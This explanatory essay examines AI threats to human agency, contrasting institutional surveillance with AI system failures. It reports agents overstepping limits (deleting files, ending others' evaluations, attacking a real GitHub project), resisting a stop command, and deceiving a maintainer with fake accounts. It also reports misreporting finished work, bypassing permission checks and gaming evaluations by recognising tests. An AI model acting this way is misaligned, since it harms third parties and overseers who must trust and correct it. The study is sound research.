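# Threats to human agency from AI: institutional use and surveillance compared with system failures

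## What does it mean for AI to threaten human agency directly or indirectly?

Human agency is a person's freedom and ability to act on their own choices. Artificial intelligence (AI) can reduce it in two ways. A system can do something that neither its makers nor its users wanted, or an institution, such as an employer, a police force or a private business, can use a properly working system to watch people, manage them or make decisions about them. For short, the first threat can be called direct and the second indirect. These terms need some care because they can also describe whether a machine itself acts on a person or does so through someone who uses it.

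### A deleted syllabus and a guarded arena

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for a user) made by Anthropic, to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, then went to lunch. The agent deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* in November 2026. It also failed to do the job. According to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*, the agent finished by listing one wrong citation, to page 485 instead of 484, and saying that the notes were still unedited. The deletion served neither Baude's purposes nor Anthropic's, and he recovered everything from the version history in Dropbox, a file storage service.

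Facial recognition equipment worked as intended at Madison Square Garden, an arena in New York. The company that runs the arena used the software, which matches a face on camera against stored images, to keep out lawyers who had sued it. The Free Speech Project's *Madison Square Garden's use of facial recognition technology to bar certain lawyers* (2023) describes the several lawsuits that followed, an inquiry by a state attorney general, and a state judge's view that the policy broke civil rights law. amNewYork reported that staff removed Benjamin Pinczewski, a fan of the New York Rangers hockey team, from a game because his law firm was working on a case against the arena. A state senator counted three earlier removals. The owner, James Dolan, defended the policy, according to Fortune's *Madison Square Garden owner James Dolan stands by his decision* (2023).

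Both men were temporarily unable to do something lawful and ordinary that they had chosen to do. A more careful agent would have prevented Baude's problem, but more accurate cameras would only have found Pinczewski faster.

### What a person can lose

*Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines autonomy in its plainest sense as governing oneself. Policy documents on AI often call for autonomy to be protected, but the philosopher Carina Prunkl (2022) pointed out in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* that they differ on what the risks to it are. An expert group of the European Commission opposed unjustified coercion, deception and manipulation. Other documents called for people to keep control of "autonomous" machines. In that phrase, the word refers to a machine's ability to operate without human control, known as system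 autonomy, which is different from a person's autonomy.

Prunkl defines human autonomy as a person's effective capacity to act on beliefs, values and reasons that are in some relevant sense their own. A person can lose the capacity to act without losing ownership of those beliefs, values and reasons, and vice versa.

Authenticity concerns whether a person's beliefs and values are their own rather than the product of manipulation or distortion. Suppose a streaming service shows a viewer a predicted rating of five stars for a series, and she then watches it and gives it five. Her rating may reflect the prediction rather than her own taste. In experiments by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, which Prunkl cites, an algorithm's recommendations significantly influenced the ratings that people gave to videos. But outside influence alone does not make a taste inauthentic, since upbringing and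 company shape everybody's tastes. Under a prominent test from the philosopher John Christman, a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically. By that test, the viewer's rating may still be hers if she learns about the nudge and stands by it. As Prunkl notes, it also follows that nobody can establish manipulation from behaviour alone, without finding out whether users endorse their decisions.

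Agency, the second part, concerns whether people can act on what they believe and value. A woman who wants a particular flat, and can afford it, loses agency if a screening program turns down every application she sends. Her wish remains entirely her own. The philosopher Catriona Mackenzie, in a chapter of Veltman and Piper's collection *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), sets out two sorts of condition for this side of autonomy, which she calls self-determination:

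- Freedom conditions are the political and personal liberties that a self-determining life needs, such as freedom of expression, association and movement, and freedom from arbitrary arrest.
- Opportunity conditions are the openings that must exist around a person before there is any real choice about what to value, who to be and what to do.

Someone can have every liberty on the first list and still have no real options. Mackenzie gives priority to opportunity because she thinks some freedoms matter much more than others, and the important ones are those that open up such options. Theorists who think of liberty mainly as the absence of interference would put the liberties on the first list ahead of opportunity.

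Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy depends on outward conditions. Marina Oshana argues that a person under the effective control of others is not self-governing, even if they accept the position. Christman objects that this denies autonomy to people who live under crushing oppression but still make plans and hold commitments that are plainly their own. Mackenzie shares Oshana's intuition but thinks Oshana puts too much into one concept. If self-determination and self-governance are separate dimensions that affect each other, a prisoner can have very little self-determination and a good deal of self-governance. This is a good reason to distinguish agency from authenticity when discussing AI too, since a person's values can be intact when the guards arrive, as Pinczewski's were.

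Mackenzie also distinguishes autonomy over a single decision, over one area of life such as work, and over a life as a whole. The arena's ban affected evenings out. If every landlord in a city used the same software with a similar list, the effect on a person's life would be much greater.

Competence, the skill and understanding needed to choose and act, is harder to classify. Prunkl lists its loss among the threats to agency because people who routinely outsource medical or financial decisions may lose the ability to make them. Mackenzie puts competence on the inner side, next to authenticity, because a person needs it to weigh information against their own values. But she also gives a reason to place it under agency when she observes, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that many options are open only to people with the relevant skills. Competence is therefore best understood as supporting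 both parts. Someone who has left the household budget to an app for ten years may be unable to tell which of two mortgages suits them, and also unable to negotiate for the one they prefer.

### Why better design is only part of the answer

Prunkl's account of indirect threats starts from agency. In later work she uses the example of facial recognition, which makes surveillance more effective. Those who run the surveillance can then use it to undermine basic freedoms. In such a case, AI is a facilitator and affects agency indirectly. She concludes that rules about how developers design AI systems can only partly succeed, because the largest effects on autonomy come from how people deploy the systems. These effects include good ones, such as giving a patient better access to health care.

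An incident in Minneapolis illustrates facilitation. Biometric Update's *ICE, FBI expand facial recognition use to protest investigations* includes an account from Nicole Cleland, who volunteers with a group that observes US immigration agents. She said that in January 2026 an agent she had never met walked up to her car, addressed her by name and told her that he had facial recognition. If Cleland's account is right, software may have supplied her name, but the agent decided to approach her and tell her about the technology.

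London helps separate objections to surveillance itself from objections to its errors, because the reported error rate there is very low. By the Metropolitan Police's own figures, given to Reuters for *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), live cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced 10 false alerts, or about one in 300,000. Campaigners still objected strongly when the police first used the cameras at a protest, in May 2026. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, Matthew Guariglia likewise argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (2025) that the technology is too dangerous in police hands whether or not it is fully accurate.

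One can reject that verdict and still accept Prunkl's point. The police credit the cameras with helping to arrest around 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024, and a High Court judge found their use lawful. Her point holds as long as the benefits and harms both depend on who is on the watchlist, where the cameras are and what officers do next. The New York arena supports it too. Gizmodo's *Madison Square Garden Bans Fan After Surveillance System IDs Him* describes a man who had once designed a T-shirt critical of Dolan but never wore it to the venue. Facial recognition's role is less certain in his case than in the lawyers' cases, but extending the bans from litigants to critics would have required only a new entry on a list, with no new technology.

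Technical design can only partly protect human agency from AI. Engineers can build in some limits on surveillance. The London police, for example, say their system deletes a passer-by's biometric data immediately after the comparison. Prunkl mentions privacy techniques of this kind, along with bans on particular uses, such as the European Commission's proposed ban on real-time remote biometric identification, and a general precautionary principle, which developers dislike. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly recommends layers of independent safeguards, so that one can fail without disaster, but adds that they mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use. They may do less about systemic risks, which come from AI's wider effects on society.

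### Three worries in one sentence

"Humans should retain the power to decide" is a typical line from AI ethics guidelines. Prunkl finds at least three different fears in it.

The most dramatic fear is that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, takes all power from humans. A more modest fear is that bad design leaves the operator of a particular system unable to take back control when it matters. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, experienced a minor case of this in February 2026. 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* describes how she tested an assistant called OpenClaw on a trial mailbox, where it worked as expected, and then connected it to her real one. The assistant began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued despite her commands to stop.

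The third fear is that organisations or governments may arrange their work around AI systems in a way that leaves no place for human decisions. This could happen even if every system followed its instructions exactly and had a working off switch, because there might be nobody with the authority to use it.

A reliable stop command would have helped Yue. It does nothing for a person whose case no official is allowed to reconsider, and it may do little against a superintelligence that can bypass it. So a guideline that calls for "human control" without saying which threat it is meant to prevent gives engineers and legislators very little guidance.

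### Where a harm begins and how it arrives

The word "direct" is ambiguous when applied to threats from AI. Prunkl's 2022 paper says that AI might restrict basic liberties directly, for example through military drones, or indirectly, by enabling large-scale surveillance. But a state deploys both the drones and the cameras, so both examples are indirect if an indirect threat is one that comes from the way an institution uses AI. They differ in the last step, since a drone strikes a person itself, while a camera system passes information to somebody who then acts.

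AI threats to human agency can differ in where the harm originates and how it reaches the person. The harm may originate in something the system did against the intentions of the people who built or deployed it, or in what an institution set out to do with the system or allowed to happen through the way it organised things. The system may act on the person itself, or affect them through someone's use of its output. Either origin can occur with either causal path, which gives four combinations.

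| | The system acts on the person itself | Someone acts on the system's output |
|---|---|---|
| **The harm originates in the system** | An agent deletes a professor's files | Officers question the wrong person after a false match |
| **The harm originates in the institution** | A drone strikes the target its operators chose | Guards eject a lawyer after a correct match |

Whether the threat is direct or indirect matters in practice, because a person who stands between the system and its target can catch mistakes. In London, officers judged all 10 false alerts to be wrong, and the police say no false alert has ever led to an arrest. But this safeguard works only against errors. The arena guard also stood between the software and the lawyer, but the guard's job was to carry out the policy.

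Origin is the better basis for sorting threats because it indicates whether the system or the conduct of the institution behind it has to change. Sorting by path would group Baude's deleted notes with a drone strike that went to plan. From here on, a direct system failure is a harm that originates in what an AI system does, against the intentions of those who built or deployed it. An indirect threat is a harm to agency that originates in how an institution uses, organises or governs AI, even if the system works as intended. A drone that hits its chosen target is therefore an indirect threat, contrary to the 2022 wording, while one that malfunctions and hits someone else is a direct system failure. "Indirect" here does not mean slower or milder, and the person harmed may notice no difference.

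General usage is looser than this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers a series of questionnaires to seek consensus. Its single category for loss of human agency and autonomy covers both people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. The participants' comments reflect this breadth. One feared that society would lose track of millions of interacting AI agents, another put the main responsibility on users and their habits of delegation, and a third put it on developers. The second comment raises a case that the classification by origin does not cover well. If someone freely hands a decision to a machine that works as it should, no system has failed, and no institution has acted on them unless it made declining impractical.

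## How can an AI system's own behaviour take choices away from people?

An AI system can take a choice away from someone even when nobody wants it to. It may give people wrong information that they act on, or reach a poorly chosen goal in a way its makers never intended. It may also deceive people, exceed its authority or keep going when someone tries to stop it. In July 2026, an agent deceived people and exceeded its authority during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI and the agent's developer have since replayed the episode many times to find out why.

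### Wrong output that people act on

Suppose a bank's program misreads an applicant's income and a clerk relies on the figure. The applicant loses a loan she qualified for. The error also undermines the clerk's choice, since he would have decided differently if he had seen the right figure.

Such errors are hard to anticipate because AI ability is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic mistakes in a long task. Someone who has seen a system do difficult work well has little reason to check its work on easier tasks.

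Agents can also misreport their own work. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 model was less likely than earlier models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. A user who believes such a claim may discover the problem too late to do the task another way.

### A goal that leaves something out

People can rarely write down everything they want, so they give an AI system a simpler goal, such as a high score or a test to pass. If the easiest way to achieve that goal damages something its makers cared about but did not mention, the system may do it anyway. For example, a video recommender rewarded for viewing time may learn to keep people watching through an evening they had meant to spend on something else. People lose their say over whatever the goal leaves out, because the goal gives no weight to their consent.

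Everyday instructions have the same weakness. *Section 4a*, a summary of a safety document that Anthropic published in April 2026, describes a case where a user asked a model to end one particular evaluation, a test running on a shared system. The model ended everyone's evaluations, so the user's colleagues lost the decision about when their own work should stop. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the American security think tank IST, reports that nearly all the severe incidents in Anthropic's document involved earlier internal versions of the model, Mythos Preview.

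More careful instructions would help, but nobody can list every action an agent should avoid. The user in this case had no obvious reason to add that the other evaluations should keep running.

### An agent that deceives, oversteps or resists correction

Alignment, in the definition that AISI (2026) uses, is whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits that people have given it. A misaligned agent can take different things from a person depending on what it does:

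- If it deceives them, they still make a decision, but they make it about a situation that does not exist.
- If it exceeds its authority, it makes a decision that belonged to them.
- If it resists correction, they lose the power to change their mind, as Summer Yue did when her assistant went on deleting emails after she told it to stop.

An agent does not need ambitions of its own to do any of this. In AISI's test, the task was enough.

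### The test in July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test to compare two simulated computer networks that AISI uses to measure hacking ability. AISI ran seven models on the networks, 122 times in all, and asked each agent to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet. It also switched off the cyber safeguards, the filters developers normally use to block dangerous hacking activity, to see the most the models could do.

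Agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried the methods the exercise intended and failed. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), it then noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and wrongly assumed that a stranger's project there was part of the exercise. The agent submitted malicious code to the project in a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected the code.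 The agent then created fake accounts and used them to assure the maintainer that the code was safe. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when its time ran out.

The maintainer could say no throughout, but the agent tried to mislead them about who supported the code. Maintainers sensibly listen when several apparently independent people vouch for a piece of code, but here those people were all the same agent. The people who used the software would have had even less choice, since they would have known nothing about the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

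In a number of runs, a mistake in the task instructions led Mythos 5 to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the permitted scope. But it also went outside the scope in some runs where it had everything it needed to succeed as intended, so the mistake cannot fully explain its behaviour.

### Replaying the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) tested whether the agent would have stopped if it had known more about its target. An agent on a long task produces more text than it can process at once, so the software around it periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. They added as many as 16 statements that implied or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet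 access was real. Then they either let the model continue, with simulated tools that could not affect anyone, or asked it about the target.

With about four of the added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16, it still continued to prepare or carry out the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. An explicit ban therefore worked far better than information about the victim, but it is poor protection for a stranger because it depends on whoever runs the agent having thought to forbid the right thing.

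Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. It often cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many real programmers do. Sometimes it argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking an outsider, so the outsider must be part of the exercise. In some answers it took the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid arguments for treating the maintainer as real, and they call the pattern "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish the task, but they had no access to the training details that could confirm or refute this.

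In Anthropic's own replays, the timing of a warning made a large difference. A warning in the model's notes before the attack began reduced the share of runs in which it attacked from 83% to 13%, Infobae reports. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of runs, or 5% when the researchers inserted evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum", because the model's own progress notes led it to treat the plan as sound. Momentum may also explain why AISI's added facts had so little effect, since AISI's replays started when the code was ready to submit. Victims usually find out about an attack after it has started, when evidence has the least effect.

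Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" that it had not seen in any internal evaluation. It also concluded that the model had no goals of its own and stayed focused on the assigned task throughout. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the company said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but that the underlying failures were not necessarily specific to cyber incidents. However, Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's own analysis of another incident, in which one of the company's monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

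### Newer models, and whether they have improved

In Anthropic's replays from the same starting point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0–13%, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios, each giving a model a security exercise with a stated target and a record of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its written reasoning for not trying when it didn't.

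| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
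| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it found no workable way to attack, so it might attack where doing so is easier.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 look far safer, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate what it would do to people it believed were real, because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

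After pre-release tests, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but Mythos 5 went on to attack far more often in AISI's scenarios. The true gap may be smaller than the one in the table, because Opus 4.8 often ran out of space before the exercise ended. Even so, a broad assessment can evidently miss a weakness that appears mainly in long, difficult tasks.

### How the set-up affects behaviour

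The software developer Simon Willison was not surprised that the agents attacked real targets, because they had internet access and no cyber filters. He was most surprised that AISI had run them without any network sandboxing, meaning restrictions on what they could reach online. AISI accepts some of this criticism. It had not told the agents to keep away from real people, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed such instructions. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July through a general security alert. AISI is now adding tighter network controls and live monitoring.

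The set-up does not explain everything, however. Only one of the 79 runs with other models in the same evaluation involved any unsanctioned action.

A model can have better reasons than it did here for mistakenly believing that everything is simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In all four, the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Correct instructions and a closed connection could have prevented the harm without any change to the model.

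Running many agents on the same challenge caused another problem in July. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with the others, along with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had left behind. AISI reported that later agents found and used these. Tighter network controls could have prevented this.

Developers can also withhold a model from the general public. Kumari reports that Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic also restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners. In July, however, the agent reached a stranger's project even though a trusted tester was using it. Restricting access limits who can use a model, but it does not protect everyone else from what the model does when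 those users run it.

### From tests to ordinary use

The 60% figure for Mythos 5 comes from simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the usual filters were off, so it does not estimate how often the model attacks people in everyday work. AISI says the models in its July test were not commercially available in that configuration. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing and could not say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

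Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as its four incidents. The transcripts included security exercises, other tests and training runs, and the search looked first for signs of internet access, so it was not a survey of customers' experience.

In real work, the problems seem smaller and rarer. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In those cases the user lost the choice of what to permit, perhaps without noticing. An AI system can also cause harm in ordinary use without deceiving anyone, as happened when William Baude's lecture notes were deleted.

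In separate tests, AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage AI safety research, but it could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised they were being tested. Mythos Preview was also about twice as likely as the older Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage already under way, which resembles the momentum in the July attack.

### Loss of control

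The failures described so far leave people able to intervene, at least eventually. In most writing on AI safety, "loss of control" means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. People would then lose the ability to reverse the systems' decisions, as well as particular options.

Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliability, and put risks to human autonomy in a separate category of systemic risks. They report that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough, given how severe it could be, to deserve serious attention. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. They also warned that testing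 before release had become less reliable, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

The July incident fell well short of loss of control. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its security alert, and no agent tried to break out of the environment that isolated it from AISI's other systems. But the incident gives more reason to worry that agents are willing to deceive people, a concern that was mostly theoretical until recently. It also shows that harmful activity can continue for days before anyone notices.

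Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to measure how close a system is to the conditions for such an outcome. They scored 13 models on misaligned motive (M), the capability to do harm (C) and the ability to evade monitoring (E), and multiplied the results:

risk score = M × C × E

Because the score is the product of the three factors, a low value on one pulls down the whole score. If each factor ran from 0 to 1, a system with 0.8 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evasion would score 0.064. A system with 0.5 on all three would score 0.125, almost twice as much.

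The researchers then placed the models in 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only when a model achieved a harmful objective without a monitor noticing. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. Capability alone did not account for the differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, and the two differed in their ability to evade monitoring. This gives some hope of reducing the risk without making models less useful. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because Huang and colleagues built the test cases from the same factors as the score. The models were also older than those in AISI's investigation, and nobody can check the score against a real loss of control.

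Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe misalignment which is both pervasive and undetected is very unlikely. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview in April. An author at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed with that earlier conclusion, but largely on the basis of prior expectations. The author found that Anthropic often relied on weak evidence that its tests would have caught a seriously misaligned model, and warned that the same gaps could invalidate its assessments of future models.

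## How does surveillance limit people when the technology works as intended?

Surveillance can limit people even when no system malfunctions and no AI agent disobeys instructions. Someone collects information about a person, identifies them, links the record to others, draws a conclusion and acts on it. AI has made the steps between collection and action much cheaper. The person may then be punished or banned from something, or may give up lawful activities for fear of this. Living under unchecked power is a third kind of loss, even if nobody uses that power, though philosophers dispute this.

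### From a record to a decision

Surveillance systems often use data that was collected long before anyone thought of applying AI to it. Florida drivers were photographed to get a licence, and AI has since made many of those photographs searchable by face. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that a county sheriff runs a face database containing about 25 million of them and about 15 million mugshots, which 221 local, state and federal agencies can search.

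To identify someone, facial recognition software turns their face into a numerical code, compares it with stored codes and gives each comparison a similarity score. Police can search a large database for the faces closest to one in a crime scene picture, or they can point live cameras at a street and compare everyone who passes with a shorter watchlist. London's watchlist had about 16,800 entries in January 2026.

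Linking means joining records from different places, such as a name, a set of forum posts and a home town. It used to take a lot of labour because somebody had to read the material. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can connect pseudonymous accounts to real people at scale and do it better than older methods. Those methods needed structured data, so in many cases they could not have worked on accounts that contained only ordinary writing. The researchers used publicly available models. They doubt that AI companies could block such attacks, because each one consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which all look harmless.

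Suppose an office holds 100,000 old forum posts and wants to know which writers oppose a new law. At a minute per post, a clerk would need about 1,670 hours to read them, roughly ten months of full-time work. Few offices would put that much time into people they had no reason to suspect. If software can read the posts instead, the writers lose the protection that a shortage of clerks gave them, even though the office holds the same posts as before.

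Language models can draw wrong conclusions from surveillance records. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) describes a simulation of Allentown, Pennsylvania, that produces realistic records about invented residents, so researchers know the right answer to every question. When asked to investigate crimes using these records, most models failed because they named people whom the evidence did not implicate. A few of the most advanced models could link identities across companies, reconstruct a person's day and refrain from drawing a conclusion when the evidence was too weak. Even they sometimes treated presence near an incident as participation, or a gun licence as a sign of guilt. A careful investigator would check such conclusions, but someone who only wants a list of people to keep away from a rally may not.

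AI can also help design the surveillance system itself. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), researchers asked the chatbot directly for help with surveillance 55 times, without trying to get round its safeguards, and it complied 33 times. One request concerned a system to recognise faces on 500 camera feeds at once. A small police force or company may no longer need a specialist to draw up a plausible plan, though a plan is still some way from a working camera network.

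The last step, acting on a match, depends on what the system's operator wants. London's police use their facial recognition watchlist to find people they want to arrest and to check on people under court orders. In July 2025 an alert led officers to a registered sex offender whose order banned software that hides browsing history. They found that he was using such software, and he is now serving 20 months in prison, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

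### Punishment and exclusion

The lawyers Madison Square Garden turned away missed only an evening out, but a government can use the same technology against political protest. The best evidence that this works comes from China.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest in China with records of government purchases. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest, with most of the increase in the following quarter.

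It is harder to show that the purchases reduced later protest. Places with a lot of unrest buy more of the technology, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied the effect of weather that makes unrest more likely, which police cannot control. In prefectures where the police had already bought more facial recognition, such weather led to less unrest than elsewhere. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect richer or more technically advanced local governments.

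Police forces that bought more of the technology later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This matters for agency because a government that needs thousands of officers to suppress a protest depends on their willingness to do it.

The suppliers also benefited. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, including commercial products, and such companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Their measure of unrest comes from a database of news reports, so it misses protests the news didn't cover. A smaller protest could mean that the police stopped the organisers or that people were afraid to come.

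### Self-censorship

Researchers use the term "chilling effect" for cases where people give up lawful conduct because they believe someone is or may be watching. The effect is hard to measure because nobody records what people decide not to do.

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about the online surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) compared monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles before and after these revelations, using data from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered topics that matched the US Department of Homeland Security's terrorism-related keywords, such as al-Qaeda. The average fell from about 2.78 million views a month to 2.25 million, or by nearly a fifth.

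An average can mislead if traffic was already changing, so Penney also fitted a trend line that could break in June 2013:

views = β0 + β1 × month + β2 × (after June 2013) + β3 × (months since June 2013) + error

In this equation, β0 is the starting level, β1 is the monthly growth before the revelations, β2 is the sudden change, and β3 is the change in monthly growth afterwards. With all 48 articles included, the sudden change was a drop of 995,085 views, more than 30% of the total for May. But two conflicts in Gaza had sent a huge number of readers to the article on Hamas. Without that article, the drop was just under 25%, and growth of about 41,000 views a month turned into a decline of about 26,000 a month.

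Some of the drop probably had nothing to do with surveillance, since English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its views at the same time. After Penney adjusts for this, a fall of about 10 percentage points remains, which is still twice the 5% fall that Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found in Google searches for sensitive terms.

The comparison groups only partly support the finding. Articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and port authorities, showed no significant drop. One set of articles on domestic security agencies showed a significant drop, but it was no longer significant after Penney corrected for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's. A true control group was impossible because the surveillance potentially affected everyone online. Page views also do not show where readers lived or whether they found the same material on another site.

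Penney also asked 415 internet users to rate the topics from 1 to 5. They thought reading about the topics was unlikely to get them into trouble (1.95 on average). They were more inclined to avoid the topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online, but the average was still below the middle of the scale (2.62). These ratings are consistent with a moderate effect, perhaps concentrated among more cautious readers.

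In an experiment published in 2016, communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff showed some participants a notice about government monitoring, then asked whether they would respond to a Facebook post about US airstrikes. The notice had the largest effect on people who thought others disagreed with them, making them less willing to speak. Stoycheff measured what participants said they would do, which may differ from what they do on their own accounts.

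This research examines how people behave when they think someone may be watching, but none of it tested AI surveillance. AI could give people more reason to think they may be watched. In 2013, a reader could assume that no analyst had time to monitor her. She has less reason to assume that now, although these studies cannot show whether people have become more cautious as a result.

### A power that nobody uses

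The NSA's programmes were already running before the June 2013 leak. Someone who read about al-Qaeda that May faced the same monitoring as someone who read about it in July, but the May reader did not know she was being monitored. If she read whatever she liked and no official ever looked at her record, it is not obvious that she lost anything.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account implies that she had. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that people are free only if nobody has an unchecked power to interfere in their choices. He calls being subject to such a power domination, even if nobody uses it. A standard example is a slave with a kind master who never gives an order. The slave does as he pleases, but only because the master allows it, and the master could change his mind.

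Many liberals define freedom as the absence of interference, and on that view an unexercised power takes nothing away. The slave's position is insecure and unjust, but so far nobody has stopped him from doing anything. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a more careful version, which accepts that unexercised power can reduce freedom, but only to the extent that it makes interference likely. If there is almost no chance that an official will ever open the reader's record, she is almost as free as she would be without it. If the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, nearly everyone would count as unfree, since a person's neighbours could always band together and lock them in.

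Pettit replies that the chance of interference may be low for the wrong reasons. A person can lower it by flattering the watcher or staying away from protests, but it would be strange to say that this makes her freer. Carter and Kramer can answer that she has lost a combination of options, since she can no longer both protest and be left alone. This is a good answer for people who have to be careful, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about a watcher who would not interfere whatever they did. Pettit does not think that a group like the neighbours, which has never organised itself, holds power over anyone.

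The two views are closer on surveillance than the example of the slave suggests, because records last. An official who is not interested today may have a successor who is, and easy searching makes it more likely that somebody will eventually look. A large, permanent and searchable archive should therefore worry Carter and Kramer as well as Pettit.

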